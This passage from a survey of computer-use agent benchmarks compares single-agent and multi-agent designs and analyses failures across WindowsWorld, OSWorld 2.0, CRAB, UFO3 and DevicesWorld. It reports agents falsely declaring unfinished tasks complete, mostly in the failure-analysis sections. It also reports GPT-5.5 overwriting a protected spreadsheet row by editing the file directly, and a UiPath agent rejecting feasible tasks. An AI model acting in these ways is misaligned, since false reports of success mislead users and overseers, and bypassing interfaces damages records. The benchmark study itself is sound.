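Applications on the same computer share files and a clipboard, so an agent can move data between them far more easily than between separate devices. Sometimes it can bypass both applications' interfaces, for example by writing a short program that copies a number from a spreadsheet file into a document.

When applications share a machine, only one window at a time receives keystrokes, and the agent has to make sure it's the right one. In a failed run from *WindowsWorld*, an agent copied data from Excel to paste into Word, but the switch to Word failed and the agent pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. The clipboard also normally holds only the last item copied, so an agent that copies two numbers in a row loses the first.

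Copies can also become outdated. Suppose an agent calculates a growth rate from a sales spreadsheet and copies it into a report and an e-mail. If the agent then corrects a sales figure, the spreadsheet may recalculate the rate, but the report and the e-mail will still contain the old one. The agent has to remember everywhere it used the number, just as it would if the report were on another device.

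### Success by number of applications

WindowsWorld has 181 tasks in 17 Windows applications, including Excel, Word, Chrome and the e-mail program Thunderbird. Each task involves an average of 2.4 applications, and 77.9% of the tasks involve at least two, compared with 27.4% in OSWorld. A language model wrote the tasks to fit 16 kinds of user, such as accountants and software engineers. Four annotators then rejected tasks that were ambiguous or impossible to judge objectively.

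The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results at each of the four difficulty levels. The model received screenshots and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. This setup had the highest overall success rate, 20.4%, of the 18 that WindowsWorld tested. The numbers of tasks were calculated from the published percentages.

| Level | Tasks | Fewest actions needed (average) | Step limit | Checkpoints met | Success rate |
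|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 39 | 9.7 | 15 | 67.5% | 35.9% |
| Two or three applications in sequence | 80 | 18.1 | 25 | 49.2% | 17.5% |
| Three or more applications, or decisions that depend on what the agent finds | 50 | 27.8 | 40 | 38.6% | 14.0% |
| Impossible tasks | 12 | – | 20 | – | 16.7% |

In one second-level task, the agent must crop a logo to a square in Paint and e-mail it. In a third-level task, the agent must calculate quarterly growth from a spreadsheet, complete a Word report, save the report under a new name and send it.

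The impossible tasks involve problems such as missing files and dead web addresses, which the agent has to report. An agent that rejected every request would complete all 12 and score 6.6% overall, higher than 10 of the 18 setups scored. An agent from the automation company UiPath came close to this strategy. It got half the impossible tasks right but completed none of the feasible tasks that involved several applications. WindowsWorld explains that the agent often judged tasks to be incomplete.

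Some of the low scores probably reflect trouble entering text rather than trouble coordinating applications. The main experiments used Chinese instructions, and the harness typed text one key at a time. The Windows input method for Chinese sometimes turned these keystrokes into the wrong characters or triggered shortcuts, so agents failed to open files. When Gemini 3 Flash worked from screenshots alone, switching to English instructions raised its success rate from 17.1% to 20.0% overall, and from 8.0% to 14.3% on the third level.

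Comparing the levels also can't show how much harder an extra application makes a task, because tasks with more applications need more actions. WindowsWorld therefore compares single-application tasks with second-level tasks of about the same length. The minimum number of actions needed averaged 10.9 for the single-application tasks and 11.3 for the second-level tasks. The success rate fell from 46.2% to 14.3%, and the share of checkpoints met fell from 65.7% to 35.1%. The step limit can't explain the drop, since it was 25 for the tasks with several applications and only 15 for the single-application tasks.

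The team concludes that switching context and keeping track of several applications are the main difficulties. This is the most direct evidence that extra applications make a task harder, but it has three weaknesses:

- The comparison may involve very few tasks. The success rates would fit 6 of 13 single-application tasks and 1 of 7 others, for example.
- An AI model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judged the runs from screenshots. It agreed well with people on a sample of 100 tasks, but its mistakes came mainly from windows that covered each other or disappeared from view. Such mistakes are presumably more common when several applications are open.
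- Many runs went wrong early. In the 130 feasible tasks with several applications, Gemini 3 Flash, working from screenshots alone, missed the very first checkpoint in 23% of runs. In the team's published examples, the first checkpoint of such a task is usually just that a file or web page is open, so these agents may have failed before they had anything to transfer.

The comparison therefore supports the claim that tasks with several applications were harder for these models, but it provides less evidence about whether moving data between the applications was the reason.

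### Workflows that take a person over an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages 2.44 applications per task, almost the same as WindowsWorld, but its tasks are much longer. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one of its 108 workflows, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. This average number of applications includes applications and web services that agents chose to use. The instructions and setup require at least two in 64.8% of the workflows and only one in the rest.

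In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's rules in a PDF, finds receipts in an e-mail account and compares them with charges on a bank's website. The claim also requires personal details that appear only in an earlier expense report. While the agent is working, a new e-mail arrives that changes what it should claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user. It can access all these records from one machine, but it has to work out which ones matter and make the claim agree with them.

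To make such tasks repeatable, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues built 31 websites that imitate services such as e-mail, banking and team chat. A simulated user answers questions using a fixed set of facts. At the end of each workflow, the evaluator checks an average of 27 conditions.

At release in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows within 500 steps, with a partial score of 54.8% and an average cost of about $72 per workflow. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%, at about $25 per workflow.

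Models did much worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that Yuan, Zhou and colleagues compared by workflow length completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

But short tasks could be hard too. Of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 0.3 across five models. One reason is that some tasks require quick reactions. In a hotel booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so by the time the agent clicks, the close button is no longer where it was in the screenshot.

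In one purchase-order workflow, an agent must process requests and record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while new chat messages change the rules. Two models failed to keep the applications consistent, in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed one of the approvals. Editing the file directly let GPT-5.5 avoid using the spreadsheet program, but it also made it easier to damage a record that editing through the program's normal interface would not have changed.

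### Higher scores since June

OSWorld 2.0 scores rose quickly after its release, but many of the published figures are partial scores. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists partial scores of 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for GPT-6-Astra. These scores are for part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, and the page gives no success rates.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 44.3%, on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in October 2026. Snorkel AI was a research and data partner in the benchmark. The leaderboard also lists 31.4% for the same model with the same settings and doesn't explain the difference. A change in the benchmark may be the cause, since the June and August releases have different tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev, which tracks published results. Anthropic reported a success rate of 39.6% for Claude Opus 5 on the August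 release, according to the software company Vellum.

| System | Success rate | Partial score | Version | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June | Yuan, Zhou and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | August | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August, with changes | Anthropic |
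| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic |

According to Steel.dev, Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1, so the model's score isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, all the later success rates are well above 20.6%, and agents probably completed 1.5 to 2 times as many workflows by the autumn as in June.

Fable 5.2's success rate could be far below its partial score of 89.3%. If each of a workflow's 27 conditions held with probability 0.893, independently of the others, the agent would complete the whole workflow with probability

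$$0.893^{27} \approx 4.7\%.$$

If the agent instead met either all of a workflow's conditions or none, its success rate would be 89.3%. Real runs fall between these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 would have completed almost no workflows if its failures had been independent, since $0.548^{27}$ is less than one in ten million. Its failures were concentrated in some workflows, so it could complete others in full. The earlier results suggest that Fable 5.2 completes more than 44% of the workflows, but we can't tell how many more from the partial score alone.

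### Coordination as one ability among five

WindowsWorld and OSWorld 2.0 mix coordination with many other difficulties. In *UniClawBench*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to separate coordination from other abilities by assigning each of their 400 tasks to the ability it most requires. Eighty tasks test "cross-platform coordination", half with English instructions and half with Chinese. The others test the use of supplied tools, open-ended exploration, reasoning over long material, and understanding images, audio and video.

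"Platform" here mostly means an application or interface, not an operating system. In one task, the agent reads a PDF, creates a record in the reference manager Zotero, exports a citation and writes a note in the note-taking program Obsidian. It also has to save screenshots to prove that it used the applications. Without this requirement, an agent could write the citation and the note directly as files without opening either program.

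The grouping helps diagnose failures only if the other parts of a task are easy. An agent that misreads the PDF may fail the Zotero task even if it can coordinate applications. OSWorld 2.0 uses a more careful method, in which each workflow can have several of ten difficulty labels, such as reasoning across sources or tracking many items. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues inspect the runs to see whether the agent handled each difficulty, failed because of it or never reached it.

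UniClawBench also gives agents feedback during a run. A hidden supervisor checks their progress, and a simulated user who can't see the grading criteria responds with comments and corrections. An agent that forgets to export the citation may get a chance to correct the mistake, which WindowsWorld doesn't offer. Such feedback is realistic for a personal assistant, but it makes scores on the two benchmarks hard to compare.

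Chen, Duan and colleagues tested several models in one agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, and some of them in two others. They found that the choice of framework affected results for the five abilities more than the choice of model did. In WindowsWorld, running Qwen3-VL-Plus in a framework called Agent S3 almost doubled the share of checkpoints it met, from 17.2% to 33.5%, but Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 43%. At least for some models, a low score for coordination may therefore reflect a poor framework as much as a weak model.

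Moving information between applications is often harder on phones because one application usually fills the screen and hides the other. Phone benchmarks rarely test this. According to WindowsWorld, only 11 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks (9.5%) involve several applications, as do 11.8% of the 340 tasks in SPA-Bench, another phone benchmark. The two-app tasks in Trace2World and the composed tasks by Guo and colleagues therefore test a skill that overall scores on the older benchmarks hardly reflect.

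### Near-perfect scores in a browser

Leading agents now make very few mistakes on shorter office work. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents see only screenshots and use only browser actions such as clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

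This score is an average that includes partial credit, but the success rate can't be much lower. Claude Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks that require following a drawn line, so it must have got full marks on the other 50. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the top models by their use of the browser.

In the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. If an agent misreads an amount in a spreadsheet and copies it into a report, the two documents no longer agree. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention any limitation.

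Artificial Analysis also let agents edit the files with code instead of through the browser. The top models then scored two to three points higher, and Claude Opus 5.5's cost per attempt fell from $2.90 to $0.94. When an agent can read and write files directly, the boundaries between applications matter much less. Direct access is less useful when the information is on a bank's website or in a chat service.

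Claude Opus 5.5 has partial scores of 98% on the office tasks and 87.2% on the OSWorld 2.1 offline set, a gap of about 11 percentage points. GPT-6-Astra has partial scores of 98% and 79.5%, a gap of about 19 points. These gaps are much smaller than the one between the 98% and the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but the 20.6% is a success rate for an older model, while the 98% is a partial score for newer ones. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that agents can use single applications but not several together.

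### Applications or length

The office tasks are also shorter than OSWorld 2.0's workflows. Most allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file. The agent starts with a short brief and the files it needs. Artificial Analysis built 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of 10 source files and limits of 350 to 900 turns, but the 98% doesn't include them. The contrast with OSWorld 2.0 could therefore come from task length, the need to search for information or the number of applications.

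Claude Opus 4.8's results show that the number of applications can't be the whole explanation. It completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, where most tasks need only one application, but 20.6% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. About 35.2% of those workflows also need only one. Even if every workflow it completed was in this group, its success rate there would be at most

$$\frac{20.6}{35.2} \approx 58.5\%.$$

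Its success rate on single-application workflows was therefore well below 83.5%, and probably far below 58.5%, because it is unlikely to have failed every workflow that needed several applications. The bound is looser if single-application work excludes workflows in which agents chose to open a second application. Longer tasks are one likely reason for the drop, but OSWorld 2.0 also has more specialised software and many more conditions to meet.

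WindowsWorld's comparison of equally long tasks suggests that using several applications adds difficulty beyond task length. But it tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may have much less trouble switching windows. A better test would have current models transfer the same data between two sheets of one workbook and between Excel and Word, with 5, 50 and 200 values. If both success rates fell as the number of values grew but stayed close to each other, length would be the main problem.

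The number of facts an agent has to keep consistent may matter more than the number of applications or how long the task takes a person. In OSWorld 2.0, the models did worst when they had to infer unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicts between sources or respond to changes during the run. All of these can happen in a single large spreadsheet, but additional applications make them more likely because each can hold another version of the same date, price or approval.

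## One agent for all environments, or one for each

One agent can handle a task that has many facts to keep consistent, or several agents can share it. In the verification-code example, a single agent could operate both phones and the desktop, or each device could have its own agent. With one agent per device, each agent reads only one screen and chooses from one set of actions, and two agents can search the two phones at the same time. But the agent that fills in the form never sees the message with the code, so another agent must send it the code.

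### What agents have to pass on

Xu and colleagues tested three arrangements in CRAB, with one, two or four agents.

| Arrangement | What each agent sees | What the agents have to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | the screens of both devices | nothing, but the agent has to remember the code |
| Planner and executor | the planner sees both screens, the executor sees neither | the device, the action and every detail of it |
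| Planner and one agent per environment | the planner sees both screens, each device agent sees its own | an instruction for each device, with any values it needs |

The executor only turns the planner's instruction, such as "On Ubuntu, click element 14", into a correctly formatted action. It can't check whether element 14 is the right button. A device agent can find the button itself, so the planner can give it a broader instruction, such as "Enter the code 482913 in the form". The instruction must include the code because the desktop agent has no way to look it up. The fourth agent in the last arrangement has no device and only ends the task or submits an answer when the planner tells it to.

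A single agent avoids these messages, but it has to choose among the actions available on every device and fit screenshots from all of them into its limited history.

### The comparison in CRAB

With GPT-4o in 2024, the three arrangements had almost the same success rate, but the single agent had the best completion ratio.

| GPT-4o | One agent | Planner and executor | Planner and one agent per environment |
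|---|---|---|---|
| Completion ratio, all 120 tasks | 38.01% | 34.00% | 33.34% |
| Success rate, all 120 tasks | 14.17% | 15.00% | 14.17% |
| Successes in the 18 cross-device tasks | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cross-device runs that ended with an invalid action | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Cross-device runs that hit the 15-turn limit | 7 | 8 | 13 |

Xu and colleagues read the messages between the agents and concluded that information was getting lost. Sometimes the planner gave a correct instruction, but the agent that received it lacked the context to understand it. The single GPT-4o agent completed the dark-mode task, while both GPT-4o teams reached the last step, performed it incorrectly and reported that the task was done.

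This explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it, as they could have done by giving the other agents the planner's full history. It also doesn't fit every model. GPT-4 Turbo completed 16 tasks when split into a planner and an executor but only 11 as a single agent, with nearly equal completion ratios. With the same split, the completion ratios of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus each fell by about three percentage points, and their success rates stayed the same.

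Using a separate agent for each environment reduced invalid actions, which the harness can't carry out because, for example, the format is wrong or the chosen device doesn't support them. Invalid actions ended 7 of the single agent's 18 cross-device runs, but only 2 of the runs with separate agents, each of which had a shorter list of actions. However, of the runs with separate agents, 13 reached the turn limit and only one succeeded. With so few tasks, the differences in success could easily be due to chance.

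The arrangement with one agent per environment also made about half as much progress per token as the single agent. Teams took about twice as long per step as single agents.

In CRAB, the planner sends instructions at every step, and information can get lost each time. CRAB's results may not apply to systems where the planner hands over whole subtasks, because these need fewer messages.

### How UFO3 divides a request

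Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UFO³*, describe a system of this kind, which they developed at Microsoft and released in November 2025. It has a planning agent, an agent for each device and an ordinary program, the orchestrator, which sends out the subtasks. A request goes through these stages:

1. Each device registers with the system and supplies a profile of its operating system, hardware and tools.
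2. The planning agent reads the request and the profiles, then writes a task graph. For each subtask, it specifies what to do, which device should do it and which other subtasks must come first.
3. The orchestrator starts every subtask whose prerequisites are complete. Independent subtasks can run at the same time on different devices.
4. When a subtask succeeds or fails, the planning agent receives the result and can revise the graph by adding, removing or rewriting subtasks that haven't started. Subtasks that are already running continue, but the orchestrator starts no new ones until it has checked that the revised graph has no cycles.
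5. Stages 3 and 4 repeat until the planning agent reports the result or gives up.

In one test, the user wants the warnings and errors from three Linux servers entered in an Excel sheet on a Windows desktop and the report e-mailed to an engineer. The planning agent creates five subtasks. Three Linux agents collect the logs at the same time, then the Windows agent fills in the sheet and sends the e-mail.

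In another test, an Excel file on the Windows desktop lists the jobs for the servers. The planning agent can't assign these jobs until the Windows agent has read the file, so it has to extend the graph during the run.

Such extensions are rare, though. The planning agent changed the graph an average of 5.91 times per request, and 5.20 of these changes rewrote an existing subtask. Most often, it added the results of earlier subtasks to the instructions for a later one. The planning agent therefore also passes information between the other agents. The Windows agent has the information from the logs because the planning agent copied it into the Windows agent's instructions.

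### Results on NebulaBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested UFO3 on NebulaBench, a set of 55 tasks based on requests from five volunteers. The tasks run on a Windows 11 desktop, three Ubuntu workstations and an Ubuntu server with four graphics processors. Most involve three or more machines and concern computer administration, such as checking logs, restarting services or deploying software. Five are impossible, and the system should report that they are. All the agents used a version of GPT-5.

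UFO3 completed 39 of 55 tasks (70.9%), including 12 of the 18 hardest. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 81%. The people who wrote the requests judged whether the outcomes were right. A language model judged the subtasks from the logs and counted 83.3% as complete. Other researchers can't repeat these judgements as easily as they can rerun a verifier.

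UFO3 did far worse on DevicesWorld, with a success rate of 12.5%, even though it used a newer model there. One likely reason is that NebulaBench's Linux agents work by typing commands, while many DevicesWorld tasks require finding things in phone apps. Many NebulaBench requests, such as stopping a service on all three workstations, also don't require passing information between machines.

UFO3's agents can send each other only text, which is a serious limitation when information has to pass between machines. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that some tasks with file transfers fail for this reason. Five tasks combine a web browser on Windows with work on Linux. UFO3 completed the three that required sending only text, such as looking up a security problem and then patching the servers. It failed the two that required downloading a file on Windows and copying it to the Linux machines.

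Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that UFO3 saves 31% of the time. An average request took 243.7 seconds, while its subtasks took 289.2 seconds in total and planning took 63.3 seconds:

$$1 - \frac{243.7}{289.2 + 63.3} \approx 31\%.$$

But this compares UFO3 with a sum of its own times, not with another system. The team didn't test a single-agent system on NebulaBench because they knew of no other system that could coordinate Linux and Windows machines in this way. A single agent wouldn't need to write and revise a task graph. If it did the same subtasks in 289.2 seconds, UFO3 would save only about 16% of the time.

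Separate agents can also help when a machine fails. Zhang, Li and colleagues disconnected one of three Linux machines while all three were running the same script. When the machine came back in time, UFO3 reran the missing part. When it stayed offline, UFO3 finished the rest and noted the failure in its report. They tested only one request, so the result shows that recovery is possible but not how often it works.

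### One model with and without UFO3

DevicesWorld tests GPT-5.5 with and without UFO3, a comparison that NebulaBench lacks. The success rate was almost the same with UFO3 (12.5%) as without it (12.0%). With UFO3, the agent used about a third fewer tokens per task (278,000 compared with 413,000) but took longer (11.5 minutes compared with 7.9).

Li and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled test of the two structures. They warn against comparing step counts, because UFO3's count includes only actions on the devices, not the rounds in which its agents plan and decide. They also note that the speed of the model service affects the times. UFO3 also needed an adapter to convert its output into DevicesWorld's format, which may have affected its results.

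Li and colleagues found handover problems like those in CRAB. In some runs, the planner worked out what to do but left exact values or requirements out of its instructions to the device agent. The instructions then specified what kind of result to produce but not what it should contain.

### One model with a shared state

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by the MAI-UI Team at Alibaba, describes the opposite approach. One model operates phones, computers and browsers, and the harness preserves context and task state when work moves to another device. The model can also see its earlier observations, reasoning and actions, so a code from the phone can stay in its history while it works on the desktop, and no other agent has to pass it on.

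In the team's main example, a message about a cancelled flight arrives on a phone. The agent works out which plans the cancellation affects and searches for other flights. After asking the user for approval, it rebooks on the phone, then updates a meeting schedule on the desktop and sends it to the people concerned. Separate agents for the phone and the desktop would have to share information about the new flight times and the meetings they affect.

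Even with a shared history, the harness needs a way to send each action to the right device, because a click in the model's basic set of actions has coordinates but no device name. CRAB and DevicesWorld solve this by having the agent name a device with every action.

The model scored 92.2% on a benchmark that uses real phones and 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. So one model can be good at using both phones and computers, which weakens the case for a specialised model on each device. But each benchmark covers a single platform, so neither tests work across devices.

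### Workers on separate virtual machines

A system can also split a task that doesn't require several machines. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026), a manager writes a task graph and sends up to four workers at a time to separate virtual machines. All the workers use the same model. When one finishes, the manager reads its answer, looks at its last screenshots and decides which new files to keep for later workers. It can then revise the graph, for example by sending another worker to try a different website. Unlike UFO3, this system can pass on files as well as text.

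Koh and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld and three sets of web tasks. Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench-v2 contain mostly shorter tasks, while Odysseys has 200 long ones based on real browsing. The workers used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and the manager used either the same model or the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent | Success, same model as manager | Success, Claude manager | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, Claude manager |
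|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 162.4 | 110.3 |

The fairest test of splitting uses the same model as manager, because the Claude manager adds a stronger model to the system. In that test, splitting helped a great deal on Odysseys and little on the other three benchmarks. Splitting also slowed the work on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench-v2 with either manager. Koh and colleagues explain that the Online-Mind2Web tasks mostly have to be done in sequence and that calls to the manager take time.

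A further experiment suggests that revising the graph matters more than initially splitting the task. On 36 OSWorld tasks with a smaller worker model, the success rate was 25.0% without any planning and 27.8%, or one more task, with a graph that the manager couldn't change. It rose to 47.2% when the manager could make up to five revisions and to 58.3% with up to ten, which was eleven more tasks than with the fixed graph.

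### Live states that can't be merged

Suppose one worker leaves a route map open on its virtual machine, another leaves several campsite pages open on a second, and the user wants all of them open on the same machine. The manager can copy text and files from both, but it can't combine two running machines with their open windows, logins and unsaved work. A new machine can only start fresh or as a clone of one existing machine.

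Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) plan around this limit in *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use*. The "spine" is a chain of subtasks in which each worker continues on a clone of the previous worker's machine. "Branches" are side jobs, such as looking up prices, that run on other machines and return text or files. The system then deletes those machines.

The task graph therefore has two kinds of arrow, one for passing on a machine and one for passing on text or files. If $\deg^-$ counts the arrows into a subtask and $\deg^+$ counts the arrows out of it, the rules are

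$$\deg^-_{\text{machine}}(v) \le 1, \qquad \deg^+_{\text{machine}}(b) = 0, \qquad \deg^+_{\text{file}}(b) \ge 1$$

for every worker's subtask $v$ and every branch $b$. In words, a subtask inherits at most one machine, a branch never passes on its machine, and every branch must deliver text or a file that another part of the task uses.

The route map comes from one of the team's examples, a camper van trip to Iceland. The system by Koh and colleagues continued on the machine with the campsite pages, so it lost the map and had to rebuild the route. Spine-Branch put the map at the start of the spine and opened the other pages beside it.

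Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared both systems with a single agent on the 200 Odysseys tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the manager. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task for three worker models. The costs don't include running Qwen3.6-27B, which the team ran on its own computers.

| Worker model | One agent | Koh and colleagues' system | Spine-Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0% ($0.00) | 28.5% ($1.46) | 44.0% ($0.44) |
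| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.0% ($2.00) | 58.5% ($12.23) | 64.5% ($8.06) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0% ($1.20) | 50.5% ($5.75) | 67.0% ($2.87) |

Spine-Branch had the highest success rate with every worker model and cost 34% to 70% less than the other multi-agent system. But part of its lead may come from the settings, because Zhang, Sharma and colleagues limited the other system's manager to five revisions, while Koh and colleagues allowed ten in their main experiments and found that the extra five helped.

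With Qwen3.6-27B as the worker, Koh and colleagues' system beat a single agent by 25.5 percentage points in their own test but by only 4.5 in this paper's test, mainly because this paper's single agent did much better. The gain from splitting the work therefore depends heavily on how well researchers set up the single agent.

The single agent is still the cheapest option per success. With Qwen3.7-Plus, each completed task cost about $1.20/0.55 \approx \$2.18$ for one agent and $2.87/0.67 \approx \$4.28$ for Spine-Branch. The single agent was limited to 100 steps for the whole task, while each worker in a team had 60 for its part, so some of Spine-Branch's gain may come from having more steps in total.

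A smaller experiment on 45 of the tasks tested the spine without the branches. A single agent completed 28 tasks and the full system completed 33. The spine alone, where workers take turns instead of running in parallel, completed 32, so most of the gain came without parallel work. Each worker on the spine starts with a short instruction and the inputs it needs instead of a long history of screenshots, and it still has the open windows from the previous step. A system could get this benefit on a single phone or desktop.

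### When splitting is worth the handovers

Parallel work saves time only if the parts are long enough. Suppose a task has $k$ independent subtasks that each take time $w$, and that coordination adds time $c$. One agent needs $kw$, while $k$ agents working at once need $w + c$, so splitting is faster when

$$c < (k-1)w.$$

In NebulaBench, a subtask took about 48 seconds on average, and planning took about 63 seconds per request. Running two subtasks in parallel instead of one after the other would save about 48 seconds, which is less than the planning time, while running three in parallel would save about 96. The number of parallel subtasks needed to make up for the planning time is somewhat lower than these figures suggest, because UFO3 does part of its planning while subtasks are running.

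Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found that splitting the work usually wasn't worthwhile on OSWorld 2.0. They tested the 65 tasks for which their manager had planned at least one branch. A single agent had an average partial score of 0.22, compared with 0.16 for Spine-Branch, which ran out of time on 21 tasks. On the 44 tasks that Spine-Branch finished, the two scored almost the same. The manager had often created branches for trivial jobs, such as reading a PDF, which took only a few steps.

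The researchers then told the manager to split off only independent parts that involve substantial work. This left 19 tasks, about 18% of the benchmark. Spine-Branch scored 0.17 on these tasks and the single agent scored 0.12. The difference is weak evidence, since Spine-Branch completed only one of the 19 tasks and the single agent completed none. The researchers also tested the rule on the same benchmark they derived it from.

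It isn't always best to divide a cross-device task by device. The two lookups in the verification-code example are independent, but each takes only two taps, and the form needs exact values from both. One agent can do this faster and without passing messages to another agent, as long as the code stays in its history. Separate agents are much better suited to collecting logs from three servers, because each search can take a while, none depends on the others, and the results are text that a planner can pass on. But one agent should still fill in the whole spreadsheet, since a second agent on another machine wouldn't have the open file or its unsaved changes.

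## How runs fail

Agents fail cross-device tasks either by running out of steps or time or by reporting success when the task isn't finished. Li and colleagues analysed the failed runs of all five systems they tested on DevicesWorld. In 41.7% of these runs the agent reached a step or time limit, and in 58.3% it wrongly declared the task complete. The proportions vary by model. Qwen3.7-Plus reached a limit in 61.9% of its failed runs, whereas GPT-5.5 wrongly declared completion in 75.0% of its own.

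About 28.7% of the failed runs met at least one scored condition. Even if all of these ended with a wrong declaration, about half of the wrong declarations must have come from runs that met none. Some of those runs may still have been near misses, because if a task has only one scored condition, a file with a single wrong field scores zero.

Failed runs ended differently in CRAB, which was tested with models from 2024. Xu and colleagues ran 12 setups on the 18 cross-device tasks, and 206 runs failed. Of these, 127 (62%) reached the 15-turn limit, 66 (32%) ended with an invalid action and only 13 (6%) with a false report of completion. DevicesWorld lets an agent continue after an invalid action and allows 50 steps, so more runs get far enough to end with a declaration. The difference between the benchmarks therefore doesn't show that newer models are more prone to false reports. False reports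 also became more common when Xu and colleagues split Claude 3 Opus into a planner and an executor, rising from 10% to 28% of CRAB's 120 tasks.

### The main causes in DevicesWorld

Li and colleagues assign each failed run one main cause, the earliest major error that dominated the rest of the run. They use three categories for runs that reached a limit and five for runs that ended in a wrong declaration. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

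| How the run ended | Main cause | Share of runs that ended this way | Share of all failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a limit | never found the information it needed | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Reached a limit | never finished the operation on the target device | 34.9% | 14.5% |
| Reached a limit | didn't recover after an error message | 20.5% | 8.6% |
| Wrongly declared completion | wrong final value or device state | 45.1% | 26.3% |
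| Wrongly declared completion | unmet conditions on several devices | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| Wrongly declared completion | omitted a subgoal, used the wrong device or didn't confirm a save | 29.2% | 17.0% |

An agent that never finds the information it needs has often opened the right application. It may switch back and forth between calendar views, for example, or repeat a search that has already returned nothing. In the verification-code task, an agent failing this way might scroll through the second phone's contacts until it runs out of steps. Failure to find the needed information was the main cause in 60.0% of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 reached a limit.

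Other agents have the information but can't produce the result. One has the text for a note but gets stuck in the dialog for creating the file. Another fills in a web form but can't confirm the submission. Agents also get stuck on time pickers and on text fields that aren't ready for typing. Among runs that reached a limit, the share that failed this way was highest for Qwen3.7-Plus, at 42.0%.

In the third category, the agent gets an error message, changes its last action slightly and gets the same error or a similar one. It may have chosen a button that is no longer on the screen, named the wrong device or made a mistake in a command. But some of the errors are repeated timeouts on the Android phones, which may come from the benchmark's software. The 20.5% may therefore include some runs in which the agent didn't cause the original error.

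### How one failure stops the rest

In one DevicesWorld task about a calendar conflict, an agent can read the policy and the original spreadsheet on the Linux desktop but fail to find the correct time in the phone's calendar. It then never starts updating the spreadsheet, so a verifier on the desktop detects the old values even though the agent's difficulty was on the phone.

Suppose the same request also asked the agent to text a colleague, which it could do without the calendar. If the agent spends its last 30 steps searching the calendar for the time it needs, it neither updates the spreadsheet nor sends the text. It can't update the spreadsheet without that time, but it fails to send the text only because it has no steps left.

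The partial score also depends on where in the chain an error occurs. In the earlier example, the agent adds up the costs in Anna's spreadsheet and sends Ben the total. This task has five subtasks, two of which are transfers. If the first transfer fails, the agent completes one subtask and scores 20%. If only the second fails, it completes three and scores 60%. Each run contains one mistake, which could be the same one on the same web page.

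An agent that can't find a file, or whose login to the network drive times out, can't do any of the work that needs the file. Chen and colleagues identify such failures as one reason for the very low scores on JarvisGUI's cross-platform tasks with dependencies. Even on a single device, success fell to nearly zero when composed tasks had four or more subtasks.

### When the agent reports success

A wrong final value was the most common cause of a false report for all five systems. The result exists, usually in the right place, but its content is wrong. For example, a spreadsheet lacks a required field, or a scheduled smart-home operation is incomplete. Li and colleagues found that agents often checked only that a file existed or that a command had succeeded.

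The verifier may have wrongly rejected a few of these results, for instance because their file layout was unusual but valid.

In the second most common category, the agent has worked on every relevant device but left conditions unmet on at least two of them. For example, it may have changed the smart home correctly but got both the reply on the phone and the record on the desktop wrong. This was the main cause of 30.3% of GPT-5.5's wrong declarations.

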